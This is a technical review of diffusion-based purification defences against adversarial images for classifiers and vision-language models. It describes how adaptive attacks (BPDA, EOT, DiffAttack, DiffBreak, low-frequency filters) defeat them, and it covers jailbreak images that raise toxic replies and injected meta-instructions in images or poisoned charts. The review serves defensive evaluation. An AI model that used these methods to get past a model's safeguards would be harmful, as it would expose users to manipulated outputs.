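Only the reverse process has to be learned. Each training step picks a picture and a random time $t$, adds noise $\varepsilon$ by the formula above, and gives the result to a neural network $\varepsilon_\theta$, which predicts the noise. Training minimises $\|\varepsilon-\varepsilon_\theta(x(t),t)\|^2$ over a large collection of pictures. To predict the noise well, the network has to learn to distinguish it from irregularities that belong in pictures, such as fur, gravel and foliage.

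An image generator starts from pure noise at $t=1$ and moves back in small steps of size $\Delta$:

$$x(t-\Delta)=x(t)+\tfrac12\beta(t)\Delta\,\big[x(t)+2s_\theta\big]+\sqrt{\beta(t)\Delta}\;z,\qquad s_\theta=-\frac{\varepsilon_\theta(x(t),t)}{\sqrt{1-\alpha(t)}} .$$

The term $s_\theta$ points from the noisy image towards more probable images, and $z$ is a small amount of new noise. The process produces a new picture if it starts from pure noise, but if it starts partway, from a photograph with some noise added, it produces an image close to that photograph.

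### DiffPure

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, turned this into a defence called DiffPure. It applies the forward formula once to add noise up to a chosen time $t^*$, runs the reverse steps from $t^*$ back to 0, and passes the result to the model being defended. According to *Diffusion models meet image counter-forensics* (2023), Nie and colleagues were the first to use the forward and reverse processes this way, although Blau and colleagues developed a very similar idea at the same time.

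At $t^*=0.075$, the integral of $\beta$ is $0.1\times0.075+9.95\times0.075^2\approx0.063$, so $\alpha=e^{-0.063}\approx0.94$. The picture keeps $\sqrt{0.94}\approx97\%$ of its contrast. The noise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-\alpha}\approx0.25$, or about 32 grey levels, since one unit on this scale is 127.5 levels. An adversarial perturbation usually changes a pixel value by 2 to 8 levels.

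| Time $t^*$ | Contrast kept | Standard deviation of the noise, in grey levels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 99.7% | 10 |
| 0.04 | 99% | 18 |
| 0.05 | 99% | 22 |
| 0.075 | 97% | 32 |
| 0.10 | 95% | 41 |
| 0.15 | 89% | 59 |
| 0.50 | 28% | 122 |

The noise hides the perturbation without removing it, and a change of 8 levels shrinks only to about 7.75. Somebody who had both the clean image and the exact perturbation could still detect it by checking all the pixels together. In a 224×224 image with 150,528 colour values, a perturbation that changes every value by the full 8 levels would stand out from the noise by about 95 standard deviations. The diffusion model has neither the clean image nor the perturbation. It rebuilds a plausible picture from the noisy one, and leaves out the perturbation because a faint irregular pattern doesn't fit such a picture. The defence therefore depends on what the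 model has learned about pictures, and an attacker who can compute through the purifier may be able to find patterns that it keeps.

Smooth perturbations probably survive better, as they do under JPEG compression. Averaging over a block of 8×8 pixels reduces the noise from 32 levels to 4, so a block that the attacker has brightened by 8 levels still looks brighter. A slightly brighter patch looks natural, so the model would tend to reproduce it.

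Nie and colleagues support the method with two theorems. One shows that the statistical gap between the distributions of clean and attacked images never widens as noise increases. It doesn't give the size of the gap at the times DiffPure uses. The other limits the distance between the purified image and the clean one:

$$\|\hat x-x\|\le\|\delta\|+\sqrt{e^{2\gamma}-1}\;C_\delta+\gamma\,C_s,\qquad \gamma=\tfrac12\int_0^{t^*}\!\beta(s)\,ds ,$$

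with $\delta$ the perturbation and $C_\delta$, $C_s$ constants. (The bound holds with a chosen probability, which enters through $C_\delta$.) It equals the perturbation's own size at $t^*=0$ and only grows from there. It therefore limits how much damage purification can do, but can't show that purification removes anything.

### Too little noise and too much

*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) notes that too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, and too much removes the meaning of the image. In one of Nie and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, raising $t^*$ from 0.075 to 0.1 lowered clean accuracy from 91.0% to 89.0% and raised robust accuracy from 77.4% to 81.4%, against an attack that took the purifier into account. They used a $t^*$ of 0.15 for the larger photographs of ImageNet.

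The right amount of noise also depends on the task. For a classifier that only detected glasses on faces, Nie and colleagues used $t^*$ as high as 0.5 and still got 93.8% clean accuracy. On the schedule above, such an image keeps 28% of its contrast under noise of 122 levels. Glasses in a portrait can remain recognizable under that much noise, but the numbers on a chart's axis would not. A classifier's owner can tune $t^*$ to its one task, but an assistant's developer doesn't know in advance whether a user will ask about large objects or small print.

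*Diffusion models meet image counter-forensics* describes some later methods that steer the reverse process with the incoming image so that they can add more noise without losing the content. But the incoming image also contains the perturbation, so strong steering may bring the perturbation back.

### DiffCAP: stopping when the embedding settles

Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models*, choose the amount of noise separately for each image. Their method, DiffCAP, uses the image encoder of CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors. It works like this:

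1. Compute the embedding of the incoming image.
2. Move forward by 0.01 in diffusion time, which adds some noise.
3. Compute the embedding of the noisier image and its cosine similarity to the previous embedding. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.
4. If the similarity is below 0.96, go back to step 2.
5. Otherwise stop adding noise, and let a pretrained diffusion model denoise the image from that point.
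6. Give the result to the VLM.

An adversarial perturbation is finely tuned, so the first additions of noise should disrupt it and move the embedding a lot. Once the perturbation is disrupted, more noise of the same kind should change the embedding little.

Fu and colleagues calibrate the threshold on 100 pairs of clean and attacked images. They add noise to both images in each pair in steps and record the similarity between successive embeddings. When the similarities for the attacked images look statistically the same as those for the clean images, the clean average becomes the threshold. Repeated calibrations with 100 to 300 pairs gave 0.958 ± 0.003. This value is meaningful only for a given step size, because smaller steps make successive embeddings more similar whatever the image contains.

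My main doubt about the rule is that it tests only whether the embedding has stopped moving. DiffCAP has no clean image to compare with, so it can't directly test whether the embedding has moved to the right place. The paper's theorems show, under assumptions, that enough noise restores the right label and that embeddings settle as noise grows, but an embedding could still settle in the wrong place.

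### Captioning under attack

Fu and colleagues tested DiffCAP on LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters and OpenFlamingo with 9 billion, using 500 captioned photographs each from COCO and Flickr30k. The grey-box attack ran 100 optimisation steps per image to push the model's caption away from the correct ones, within a budget of 2/255 or 4/255.

They scored captions with CIDEr, which counts the word sequences a caption shares with several human-written captions, giving rare sequences more weight. Scores can exceed 100. TeCoA and FARE are CLIP encoders retrained to resist perturbations, here in the versions trained at 4/255. JPEG-DL is a JPEG layer with trainable settings.

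| Defence | LLaVA, COCO: clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | OpenFlamingo, Flickr30k: clean | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 60.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| TeCoA | 88.3 | 50.9 | 35.3 | 40.9 | 12.0 | 10.3 |
| FARE | 102.4 | 57.1 | 40.9 | 51.4 | 15.7 | 10.5 |
| JPEG-DL | 113.3 | 106.4 | 77.2 | 58.8 | 47.6 | 30.7 |
| DiffPure | 106.5 | 108.4 | 105.0 | 49.8 | 49.2 | 50.3 |
| CLIPure | 115.1 | 4.9 | 3.4 | 59.3 | 4.7 | 3.5 |
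| DiffCAP | 120.4 | 119.6 | 116.9 | 55.6 | 56.7 | 57.2 |

The attack destroys the captions of both undefended models, but the two diffusion purifiers, DiffPure and DiffCAP, restore them almost completely. JPEG-DL works well at a perturbation budget of 2/255 but less well at 4/255. At 16/255, its score for LLaVA on COCO fell to 5.0, while DiffPure scored 100.0 and DiffCAP 109.7. JPEG's weakness at large budgets is consistent with the rounding arithmetic in the previous section. For budgets above 4/255, Fu and colleagues set DiffCAP to add noise until at least $t=0.04$.

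The comparison with the retrained encoders favors the purifiers. A retrained encoder is part of the model, so an attacker with the model's gradients already accounts for it, whereas the attacker in these tests did not know about the purifiers. The table does not show how the two defenses would rank against a fully informed attacker.

About half of DiffCAP's lead over DiffPure at budgets of 2/255 and 4/255 comes from using less noise, which a fixed time can also do. The DiffPure scores in the table match a fixed time of 0.075. When Fu and colleagues also ran DiffPure at 0.02 for LLaVA on COCO, DiffCAP's lead shrank from 11.2 points to 5.2 at 2/255 and from 11.9 to 5.9 at 4/255. Choosing the time for each image could account for the other half. That choice should matter more when budgets vary, and at 8/255, against an attack designed with knowledge of the defence, the shorter fixed time did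 worse than the longer one.

Small differences in the table mean little. LLaVA scores 120.4 on clean COCO images with DiffCAP and 115.5 with no defence, although purification is unlikely to add information to an image. In another of the paper's experiments, LLaVA with no defence scored 125.9 on a sample of 100 COCO images.

Fu and colleagues also measured how far the purified images were from the clean originals after attacks at 4/255. Converted into grey levels, the typical error per colour value was roughly 14 to 17 with DiffPure and 8 to 10 with DiffCAP, while the attack had changed each value by at most 4. Purification therefore moves the image further from the original than the attack did. It works because the attacker chose those changes to mislead the VLM and the purifier's larger errors are not chosen that way, though they can still matter to a user if they fall on a digit.

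All of these captioning attacks are only meant to make the output wrong. A separate test on MiniGPT-4 is closer to injection, because the attacker computed images on a public CLIP encoder to make the model describe a chosen false scene. Fu and colleagues measured the similarity between the model's answer and the attacker's target text, which averaged 0.42 for clean images, 0.73 under attack and 0.47 with DiffCAP. When the attacker also refined the images by querying the model, the attacked score was 0.76 and DiffCAP brought it down to 0.44, so in both cases the similarity returned nearly to its clean level. The test used transferred and query-refined images and a single fixed question, so it doesn't show what would happen to a self-interpreting image that leaves the description intact and only shifts its tone. The earlier tone experiments give some evidence on that, since DiffPure brought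 the rate of positive answers close to its clean level.

### Why CLIPure fails at captions

CLIPure defends classification effectively under grey-box attack, but it scores almost exactly the same as no defence in the captioning table because of which vectors it cleans.

CLIP's encoder produces one vector for each patch of the image and one summary vector for the whole. To classify a picture, CLIP compares the summary vector with the vectors of phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest. *CLIPure* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) corrects this summary vector and leaves the pixels unchanged. The simpler of its two versions measures how natural the vector is by its cosine similarity to the vector for the unfinished phrase "a photo of a." It scales the summary vector to length 1, takes small gradient steps that raise this similarity, and then classifies as usual. Without the scaling,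 robust accuracy on ImageNet hardly got above 10%. The other version uses the same phrase but replaces cosine similarity with a diffusion model of CLIP vectors, taken from the image generator DALL·E 2, to measure how natural the vector is.

On ImageNet at 4/255, the simple version raised CLIP's accuracy under attack from 0% to 72.6%, with 76.3% accuracy on clean images. However, Zhang, Bi and colleagues acknowledge in a note added to the paper that the attack was not truly adaptive and that the set-up obscured the gradients, so the 72.6% is not evidence that the method resists an informed attacker.

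A VLM such as LLaVA uses the encoder's patch vectors because they carry information about what is where in the image. CLIPure cleans only the summary vector, so the patch vectors stay as the attacker made them. With CLIPure, LLaVA scored 115.1 on clean COCO images and 4.9 under attack at 2/255, almost the same as the 115.5 and 4.0 it scored without it. Fu and colleagues also think the uncleaned patch vectors are the likely reason. Their classification test supports this explanation, because there CLIPure kept 84.6% accuracy at 4/255 on a set of drawings and other renditions, more than DiffCAP's 81.1%.

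Extending CLIPure to the patch vectors would not be straightforward. CLIP's training matched only the summary vector to text, so a patch vector's similarity to "a photo of a" is weak evidence that the patch vector is natural.

### DiffPure-VLM: a model that tolerates the remains

Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models*, examined what DiffPure leaves behind at low noise settings. They purified jailbreak images for MiniGPT-4 at $t^*=0.05$ and subtracted the clean originals. The attacker's perturbation had an irregular distribution of values, but the differences remaining after purification roughly followed a bell curve, as Gaussian noise does.

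One of their measures was kurtosis, the average fourth power of the standardised values, which is 3 for a bell curve and larger when extreme values are common. They accepted anything between 3 and 6, a generous range, since even the sharply peaked Laplace distribution has a kurtosis of 6. A histogram also ignores where in the image each difference lies, and an attack depends on those positions. The models' behaviour is stronger evidence.

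Wang and colleagues paired each image with 1,200 text prompts that tend to draw out toxic replies, and counted a reply as toxic when an automatic classifier scored it above 0.5. MiniGPT-4 gave toxic replies to 34.8% of prompts with a clean image and 44.1% with plain Gaussian noise added to the image. Jailbreak images at 16/255, 32/255 and 64/255 raised the rate to 53.6%, 59.4% and 67.2%. DiffPure lowered all three rates to about 45%, close to the rate for plain noise but still above the rate for a clean image.

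They concluded that the VLM needs to learn to tolerate noise. They fine-tuned the image encoders of three VLMs on 4,467 general and 2,000 safety examples, adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of up to about 38 grey levels to 70% of the training images. This took about three hours on one GPU. DiffPure-VLM combines DiffPure with a model tuned this way. The table gives the share of toxic replies. The attacked images have a perturbation budget of 32/255, and purification runs at $t^*=0.05$.

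| Image | MiniGPT-4, original | MiniGPT-4, tuned | LLaVA-1.5, tuned | InternVL2, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 34.8% | 16.0% | 43.6% | 29.9% |
| Gaussian noise | 44.1% | 16.5% | 42.3% | 34.5% |
| Attacked | 59.4% | 53.7% | 62.5% | 70.6% |
| Attacked, then purified | 45.5% | 13.6% | 43.9% | 33.4% |

For MiniGPT-4, tuning and DiffPure work far better together than alone. Tuning alone left the attack at 53.7% and DiffPure alone left it at 45.5%, but together they reduced it to 13.6%. Some of the reduction comes from the safety examples, which more than halved the rate even for clean images.

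The LLaVA results are weaker evidence for noise training. Wang and colleagues also purified images for a version of LLaVA tuned on an older safety dataset, without their noise recipe. Its rate of toxic replies was 50.3% with a clean image, 70.4% under attack and 51.1% after DiffPure, so purification returned this version to within a point of its clean level too. Before any tuning, noise had raised LLaVA's rate only slightly, from 57.7% with clean images to 60.1% with noisy ones. Noise training seems to help mainly where a model handles noise badly. It also requires the developer to retrain part of the VLM, which purification alone does not.

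### CoDefend: learning from attacked images

DiffPure uses a diffusion model trained only on ordinary images, while *CODEFEND* (Zhu, Hua and colleagues, 2025) also trains its purifier on attacked ones. The purifier is based on InstructPix2Pix, a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion that edits an image according to a written instruction. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned it on pairs of attacked and clean images to generate the clean image when given the attacked one and an instruction to remove the adversarial noise and preserve the details. *CODEFEND* also uses a Llama 2 model to write a short text that goes before the user's question.

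Fine-tuning InstructPix2Pix is necessary. The features of images processed by the original model had a similarity of 0.50 to those of the clean images, compared with 0.84 for the fine-tuned version.

A purifier trained on attacks might handle only the attacks it has seen. To check this, Zhu and colleagues trained one version only on images from an attack originally aimed at Google's Bard assistant, then tested it on three others. VLAttack and BSA try to make BLIP's output wrong, and the third is a targeted transfer attack. The table shows how similar the captions are in meaning, and higher scores are better.

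| Model and images | No defence | DiffPure | CoDefend, image only | CoDefend, image and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP, VLAttack | 77.1 | 74.2 | 76.6 | 77.3 |
| BLIP, BSA | 77.3 | 74.1 | 77.6 | 77.5 |
| BLIP, targeted transfer | 67.8 | 81.5 | 83.8 | 81.4 |
| BLIP-2, targeted transfer | 64.9 | 78.4 | 83.3 | 84.1 |
| MiniGPT-4, targeted transfer | 69.5 | 81.5 | 86.9 | 86.9 |
| BLIP, clean | 92.8 | 83.8 | 88.7 | 88.8 |
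| LLaVA-1.5, clean | 95.1 | 79.5 | 91.0 | 91.1 |

The targeted attack succeeded on 77% to 98% of images without a defence and on none with DiffPure or either form of CoDefend. Judging by the percentages, these tests used between 127 and 151 images per model, so a true success rate of up to about 2% could have gone unnoticed. Targeted attacks also had a 0% success rate in another experiment, which used the same mixture of attacks for training and testing, but its test sets seem to have had only 18 to 32 images each.

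Neither purifier repaired the damage from the two untargeted attacks. BLIP's captions scored about 77 with or without CoDefend, far below the 93 for clean images, and DiffPure made them slightly worse. VLAttack also changes the text, which an image purifier can't undo, but BSA changes only the image. Like JPEG compression and random resizing, the purifiers were much better at preventing one particular false answer than at restoring the right one.

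CoDefend's clearest advantage is that it harms clean images less: it lowered LLaVA's score by 4 points, while DiffPure lowered it by almost 16. But Zhu and colleagues ran DiffPure with its standard ImageNet setting, which in Nie and colleagues' work means $t^*=0.15$ and noise of 59 grey levels. That is nearly twice the noise Fu and colleagues used for DiffPure, and with less noise it might have come much closer to CoDefend.

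## Attacks built with knowledge of the transformation or purifier

JPEG compression protected ResNet-50 only against an attacker who didn't know about it, and nearly all the VLM tests described so far used such an attacker. An adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence, usually has to compute gradients through it. If the gradients are wrong, the attack fails and the defence looks strong. Several times since 2018, one group has published a high robust accuracy for a defended classifier, and another has corrected the gradients and published a much lower one.

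### Why a weak defence can pass a test

Call the defence $g$ and the model $f$, so that the system computes $f(g(x))$. PGD needs to know how the loss responds to each pixel, and the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x\,\mathcal{L}\big(f(g(x))\big)=J_g(x)^{\top}\;\nabla_z\,\mathcal{L}\big(f(z)\big)\Big|_{z=g(x)} .$$

$J_g$ contains the derivative of every output pixel with respect to every input pixel. If $g$ rounds its input, these derivatives are zero almost everywhere, so the gradient is zero and PGD never updates the image. Images that fool the model still exist, but the attacker can't use this gradient to find them.

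Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, call this problem obfuscated gradients and describe three forms of it:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because the defence contains a step such as rounding or because the computation is numerically unstable.
- Stochastic gradients come from random defences. A gradient computed for one random draw may point the wrong way for the next.
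- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long computations, in which many derivatives multiplied together shrink to nothing or blow up.

A diffusion purifier is both random and very long, and faulty software can make its gradients wrong as well.

### Substitute gradients and averaged gradients

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) deals with missing gradients. The attacker runs the real defence forwards but uses a simple substitute when computing gradients. Most transformations return an image close to the one they received, so the simplest substitute is to pretend that the defence does nothing:

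$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\approx\nabla_z f(z)\Big|_{z=g(x)} .$$

Against a JPEG compression defense, each step of the attack compresses the current image, runs the model on the result, computes the gradient with respect to the compressed pixels, and uses that gradient to update the uncompressed image.

Bit-depth reduction to 3 bits shows why BPDA works. For pixel values from 120 to 127, the output stays at 109, so the true derivative is zero and PGD has no gradient to follow. BPDA computes the gradient as if the output rose with the input. If a brighter pixel would help the attack, the attacker keeps raising it until it reaches 128 and the real output jumps to 146. Each step is inexact, so the attack often needs more steps. The forward pass still has to use the real defence. When Athalye and colleagues used the substitute in both the forward and backward passes, the attack became far weaker or failed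 completely.

Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with randomness. The attacker minimises the average loss over the random operations $t$ that the defence might apply, and estimates the gradient from $k$ draws:

$$\nabla_\delta\,\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\mathcal{L}(f(t(x+\delta)),y)\big]\approx\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\nabla_\delta\,\mathcal{L}\big(f(t_j(x+\delta)),y\big).$$

The random error in this estimate shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$, so 10 draws reduce it by a factor of about 3 and 128 draws by about 11. Random resizing with padding has more than 12,000 possible outcomes, but an attacker needs to sample only a few new ones at each step, because over many steps the perturbation has to work for most of the possible outcomes.

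### The transformations that fell in 2018

Guo and colleagues tested five transformations: cropping and rescaling, bit-depth reduction, JPEG compression, and two methods that rebuild parts of the image. One drops random pixels and fills them in smoothly. The other, image quilting, replaces small patches with similar patches from clean images. The strongest transformation kept ImageNet accuracy above 60% in their own tests. They credited much of this to the attacker not knowing the defense's random choices.

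Athalye and colleagues used EOT against cropping, BPDA against bit-depth reduction and JPEG, and both against the two rebuilding methods. On 1,000 ImageNet images, accuracy with the strongest defence fell to 0%, and the model gave every image the wrong label the attacker had chosen for it. The paper gives conflicting figures for the perturbation budget. The text reports a typical change of 0.05 per colour value on a scale from 0 to 1, about 13 grey levels, but the summary table lists 0.005, about 1 level. According to a footnote, quilting may resist attacks better if the attacker doesn't know exactly how it works.

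Random resizing with padding did no better. Xie and colleagues' strongest attack had left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy on images it normally got right. That attack used a small fixed set of resizing patterns, and they had dismissed using a larger set as computationally impossible. EOT reduced the accuracy to 0.0% at a budget of 8/255. Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier got the image wrong in all 10 random draws, so the result did not depend on a favorable draw.

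These were two of nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference that were claimed to withstand a fully informed attacker. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. PixelDefend, a forerunner of the diffusion purifiers, used an older kind of generative model to move each image towards more probable ones. Its claimed robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 46%, but BPDA reduced it to 9%.

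Defense-GAN purifies an image by replacing it with the nearest one its generator can produce. Athalye and colleagues found images that the generator can produce, that look like the original picture, and that the classifier gets wrong. A perfect search for the nearest image would return these unchanged. The actual search is imperfect, which gave some protection, and the best attack succeeded only 45% of the time. Such images are a problem for purification in general, because making an image look natural removes the attack only if natural-looking images don't fool the model.

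### Diffusion purifiers and the memory problem

DiffPure looked much harder to break. According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), the original evaluation used AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and found 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

BPDA works poorly against diffusion purifiers. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares how different defences change clean images. JPEG compression and blurring barely change them, so treating these defences as if they did nothing is a fair approximation. Diffusion purifiers make larger, structured changes even to clean images, so the approximation fails.

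The alternative is to compute the real gradient, but this can require too much memory. DiffPure can run a deep network hundreds of times per image, and ordinary software stores every intermediate result until it has worked back to the input. Nie and colleagues therefore used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second differential equation. The method is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on the numerical solver.

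In 2022, Croce and colleagues re-examined score-based purification and stressed that a test has to look for the worst-case perturbation. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, by Minjong Lee and Dongwoo Kim, later replaced the adjoint method with gradients computed through a shorter version of the purification process. The shorter version removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so it fits in memory. The attacker then uses the resulting images against the full process. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. ADP is an earlier score-based purifier, GDMP uses the incoming image to steer the denoising, and DISCO purifies images without diffusion.

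| Defence | Earlier kind of test | Robust accuracy | With direct or shortcut gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | Adjoint method | 74.4% | 46.8% |
| GDMP | BPDA | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| ADP | BPDA | 66.9% | 33.5% |
| DISCO | BPDA | 47.2% | 0.0% |

GDMP's accuracy fell the most among the diffusion methods, which is consistent with the concern that guiding purification with the incoming image reintroduces the perturbation. Lee and Kim also found that AutoAttack is a weak test of these defenses. DiffPure kept 63.6% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 46.8% under plain PGD with EOT.

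In the same year, Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, solved the memory problem differently. They store only the image at each diffusion step, then rebuild and discard the rest of the computation one step at a time on the way back. They also add a second term to the attacker's loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dev}}=\mathbb{E}_t\big[\alpha(t)\,d(x_t,\,x'_t)\big].$$

Here $x_t$ is the image at time $t$ while the purifier is adding noise, $x'_t$ is the image at the same time while it is removing noise, $d$ is a distance and $\alpha(t)$ is a weight. Increasing this term makes the purifier reconstruct the image badly. The term also gives the attack a signal at many points along the chain, which is meant to help with vanishing gradients.

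DiffAttack reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 70.64% to 46.88% at 8/255. At 4/255, accuracy fell from 82.81% to 71.88% on CIFAR-10 and from 40.93% to 28.13% on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 classifier. Query-only attacks, which use no gradients, were much less effective and left CIFAR-10 accuracy at about 83%. Kang and colleagues credit the new loss term for part of DiffAttack's success, but Lee and Kim reduced accuracy to 46.84% without it, almost matching DiffAttack's 46.88%, so the better gradients may explain most of the drop.

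### DiffBreak

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, checked the gradient code and found faults in every earlier implementation they examined. One widely used library rounds the diffusion times, so software that doesn't account for the rounding can query the denoiser at slightly different times in the backward pass than in the forward pass. Standard attack programs ran randomized purifications one at a time, which was so slow that researchers used too few of them. For purifiers that use the incoming image to guide denoising, some programs left out the part of the gradient that passes through the guidance.

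MimicDiffusion shows how much that last fault can matter. It generates a picture from pure noise and uses the incoming image only for steering, so an attack that omits the steering gradients has no gradient to use. The MimicDiffusion paper reported 92.67% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Kassis and colleagues measured 25.78% after restoring the missing gradients and classifying each image by a majority vote over 128 purified copies.

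Their other criticism is of the scoring in most earlier tests, which purified each finished image once and checked the label. A purifier is random, so the result of one run is a poor guide to the next. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, had already objected that this scoring understates the danger when an attacker can resubmit the same image. If a single run fails 10% of the time and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one failure in ten is $1-0.9^{10}$, or 65%.

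The next table shows results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with both corrections applied. "Worst of 10" counts an image as correct only if all ten purified copies get the right label. "Majority" takes a vote over the ten.

| Attack | Worst of 10, earlier gradients | Worst of 10, corrected gradients | Majority, corrected gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard gradient attack | 36.9% | 17.2% | 39.5% |
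| DiffAttack | 33.8% | 15.6% | 39.5% |
| DiffHammer | 22.7% | 10.2% | 38.3% |

When the gradients are computed correctly, DiffAttack's extra loss doesn't improve the attack under majority voting. On ImageNet, with a different classifier, it made the attack weaker, leaving 42.2% robust accuracy compared with 32.8% for the standard attack. DiffHammer concentrates on the random draws in which the image is vulnerable. Its inventors argue that averaging gradients over all draws mixes these with draws in which the image isn't vulnerable. Under worst-of-10 scoring, DiffHammer leads by 18 images out of 256. Kassis and colleagues attribute this lead to random variation, but it is more than two standard errors, so selecting draws may well help an attacker who needs only one success.

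The relevant score depends on the attacker. A jailbreaker can upload an image repeatedly until one purified copy works, so the worst case matters. Someone who plants a poisoned chart can't retry on a particular reader, but each reader's assistant purifies the chart separately, so the relevant figure is the average failure rate multiplied by the number of readers.

Kassis and colleagues explain the weakness with a theorem that an attacker with accurate gradients steers the denoiser itself into producing misleading images. The theorem is close to a restatement of the fact that the gradient passes through the denoiser, and the experiments are stronger evidence. Kassis and colleagues do correct a common intuition, though, since the denoiser is also a neural network and perturbations can fool it as they fool a classifier.

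DiffPure still had 39.5% robust accuracy with majority voting, so Kassis and colleagues built another attack against it. The attacker gives every pixel its own small blurring filter and optimises the filters' weights, along with a direct change to the image. This produces a smooth, coarse alteration rather than independent changes to each pixel. The attack limits perceptual distance, measured by a network trained to judge how similar two images look, instead of limiting the change to each colour value, as is usual. It reduced robust accuracy to about 3% on CIFAR-10 with a vote over 128 copies, and to 0% on ImageNet for all three classifiers tested.

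The ImageNet result is strong evidence that denoisers' tendency to keep smooth changes is a practical weakness. It can't be compared directly with results at 8/255, because the perceptual limit allows larger changes to individual pixels.

### How defenders have replied

Some defenders accept much of the criticism. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tests attackers who know both the purifier's design and its random draws, and concludes that the defence's robustness comes from randomness and that it has little ability to remove the perturbation. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* maps how purifiers respond to small changes and similarly finds that they rarely restore the original response and more often smooth or redirect the change. The 2024 paper proposes training the diffusion model on adversarial perturbations so that the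 defence removes them as well as relying on randomness.

*TARO* (2026) presents a new purifier that uses a diffusion model to optimise the image. Its tests confirm that the low-frequency attack works on older methods, with a one-step denoiser and a version of DiffPure both at 0.0% on CIFAR-10. The paper reports that its own method is substantially more robust, including against images computed on DiffPure with the same diffusion model. However, it averaged over 20 random draws, while Kassis and colleagues used 128 on CIFAR-10. Defenders' own tests have often turned out to be too weak, so the claim needs an outside check.

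A third reply is that adaptive attacks take too long to run. Fu and colleagues describe such attacks on their purifier, DiffCAP, as having "prohibitively high time complexity". Athalye and colleagues reject this kind of argument because slowing an attack does not make the model more robust. A rough estimate supports their objection here. DiffCAP takes about 1.1 seconds per image on a data-centre GPU, so an attack with 2,000 steps and 10 random draws per step would need about 6 hours for the purifier's forward passes. Computing gradients with a memory-saving method multiplies that by about four, to around a day, plus the time for the VLM. That would deter an attacker who needs thousands of images, but not one who needs a single chart for a popular web page.

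### Adaptive attacks on VLMs

There is much less evidence on VLMs. Zhang and colleagues also tested a patch version of their self-interpreting images against JPEG, noise and DiffPure. DiffPure still held the patch near the clean rate, and people can see a patch, which is a further drawback for the attacker. This is only modest evidence for DiffPure because, as Athalye and colleagues point out, a defender has to show that no attack works, since a single successful one is enough for the attacker.

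The DiffCAP paper reports the most informative test. It attacks OpenFlamingo and LLaVA-1.5 at 8/255, once ignoring the purifier, once using BPDA, and once using both BPDA and EOT. The table gives scores with DiffCAP switched on. COCO and Flickr30k scores are CIDEr, and the other two are the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Model and task | Clean | Attacker unaware | BPDA | BPDA with EOT |
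|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo, COCO | 92.4 | 91.1 | 79.9 | 83.4 |
| OpenFlamingo, Flickr30k | 62.7 | 60.5 | 50.6 | 56.5 |
| OpenFlamingo, TextVQA | 18.6 | 17.6 | 18.2 | 16.0 |
| OpenFlamingo, VQAv2 | 47.1 | 44.6 | 44.5 | 39.5 |
| LLaVA, COCO | 122.2 | 123.4 | 115.9 | 114.9 |
| LLaVA, Flickr30k | 78.0 | 76.2 | 73.4 | 74.6 |
| LLaVA, TextVQA | 25.1 | 22.7 | 24.3 | 21.7 |
| LLaVA, VQAv2 | 69.9 | 67.5 | 65.4 | 66.9 |

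At face value, this is an excellent result. The largest loss is about 12 CIDEr points, whereas an ordinary attack lowers the undefended OpenFlamingo's score on COCO from 90.1 to 4.7. Fu and colleagues attribute the result to DiffCAP choosing a different amount of noise for each image, which they say makes gradients hard to approximate.

The results in the table suggest a weak attack instead. EOT averages over random draws, which should help against a random defence, yet adding it made the attack less damaging in four of the eight rows. On TextVQA, both models did slightly better against BPDA than against the attack that ignored the purifier. Some of these differences may be due to chance, but knowledge of the defence helped so little that the attack probably didn't use it well.

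Using BPDA makes this more likely. Lee and Kim measured DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 81.5% under BPDA and 46.8% with more accurate gradients, and testing DiffCAP with such gradients might show a similar gap. Attackers could also target DiffCAP's stopping rule, which DiffPure lacks, because an image whose embedding settled early would receive too little noise.

The attacker in this test only tried to make answers worse, so the scores don't measure how well DiffCAP would handle injection. An adaptive version of the self-interpreting image would have to get its meta-instruction through the purifier while leaving the description intact, which is a more precise goal and perhaps a harder one.

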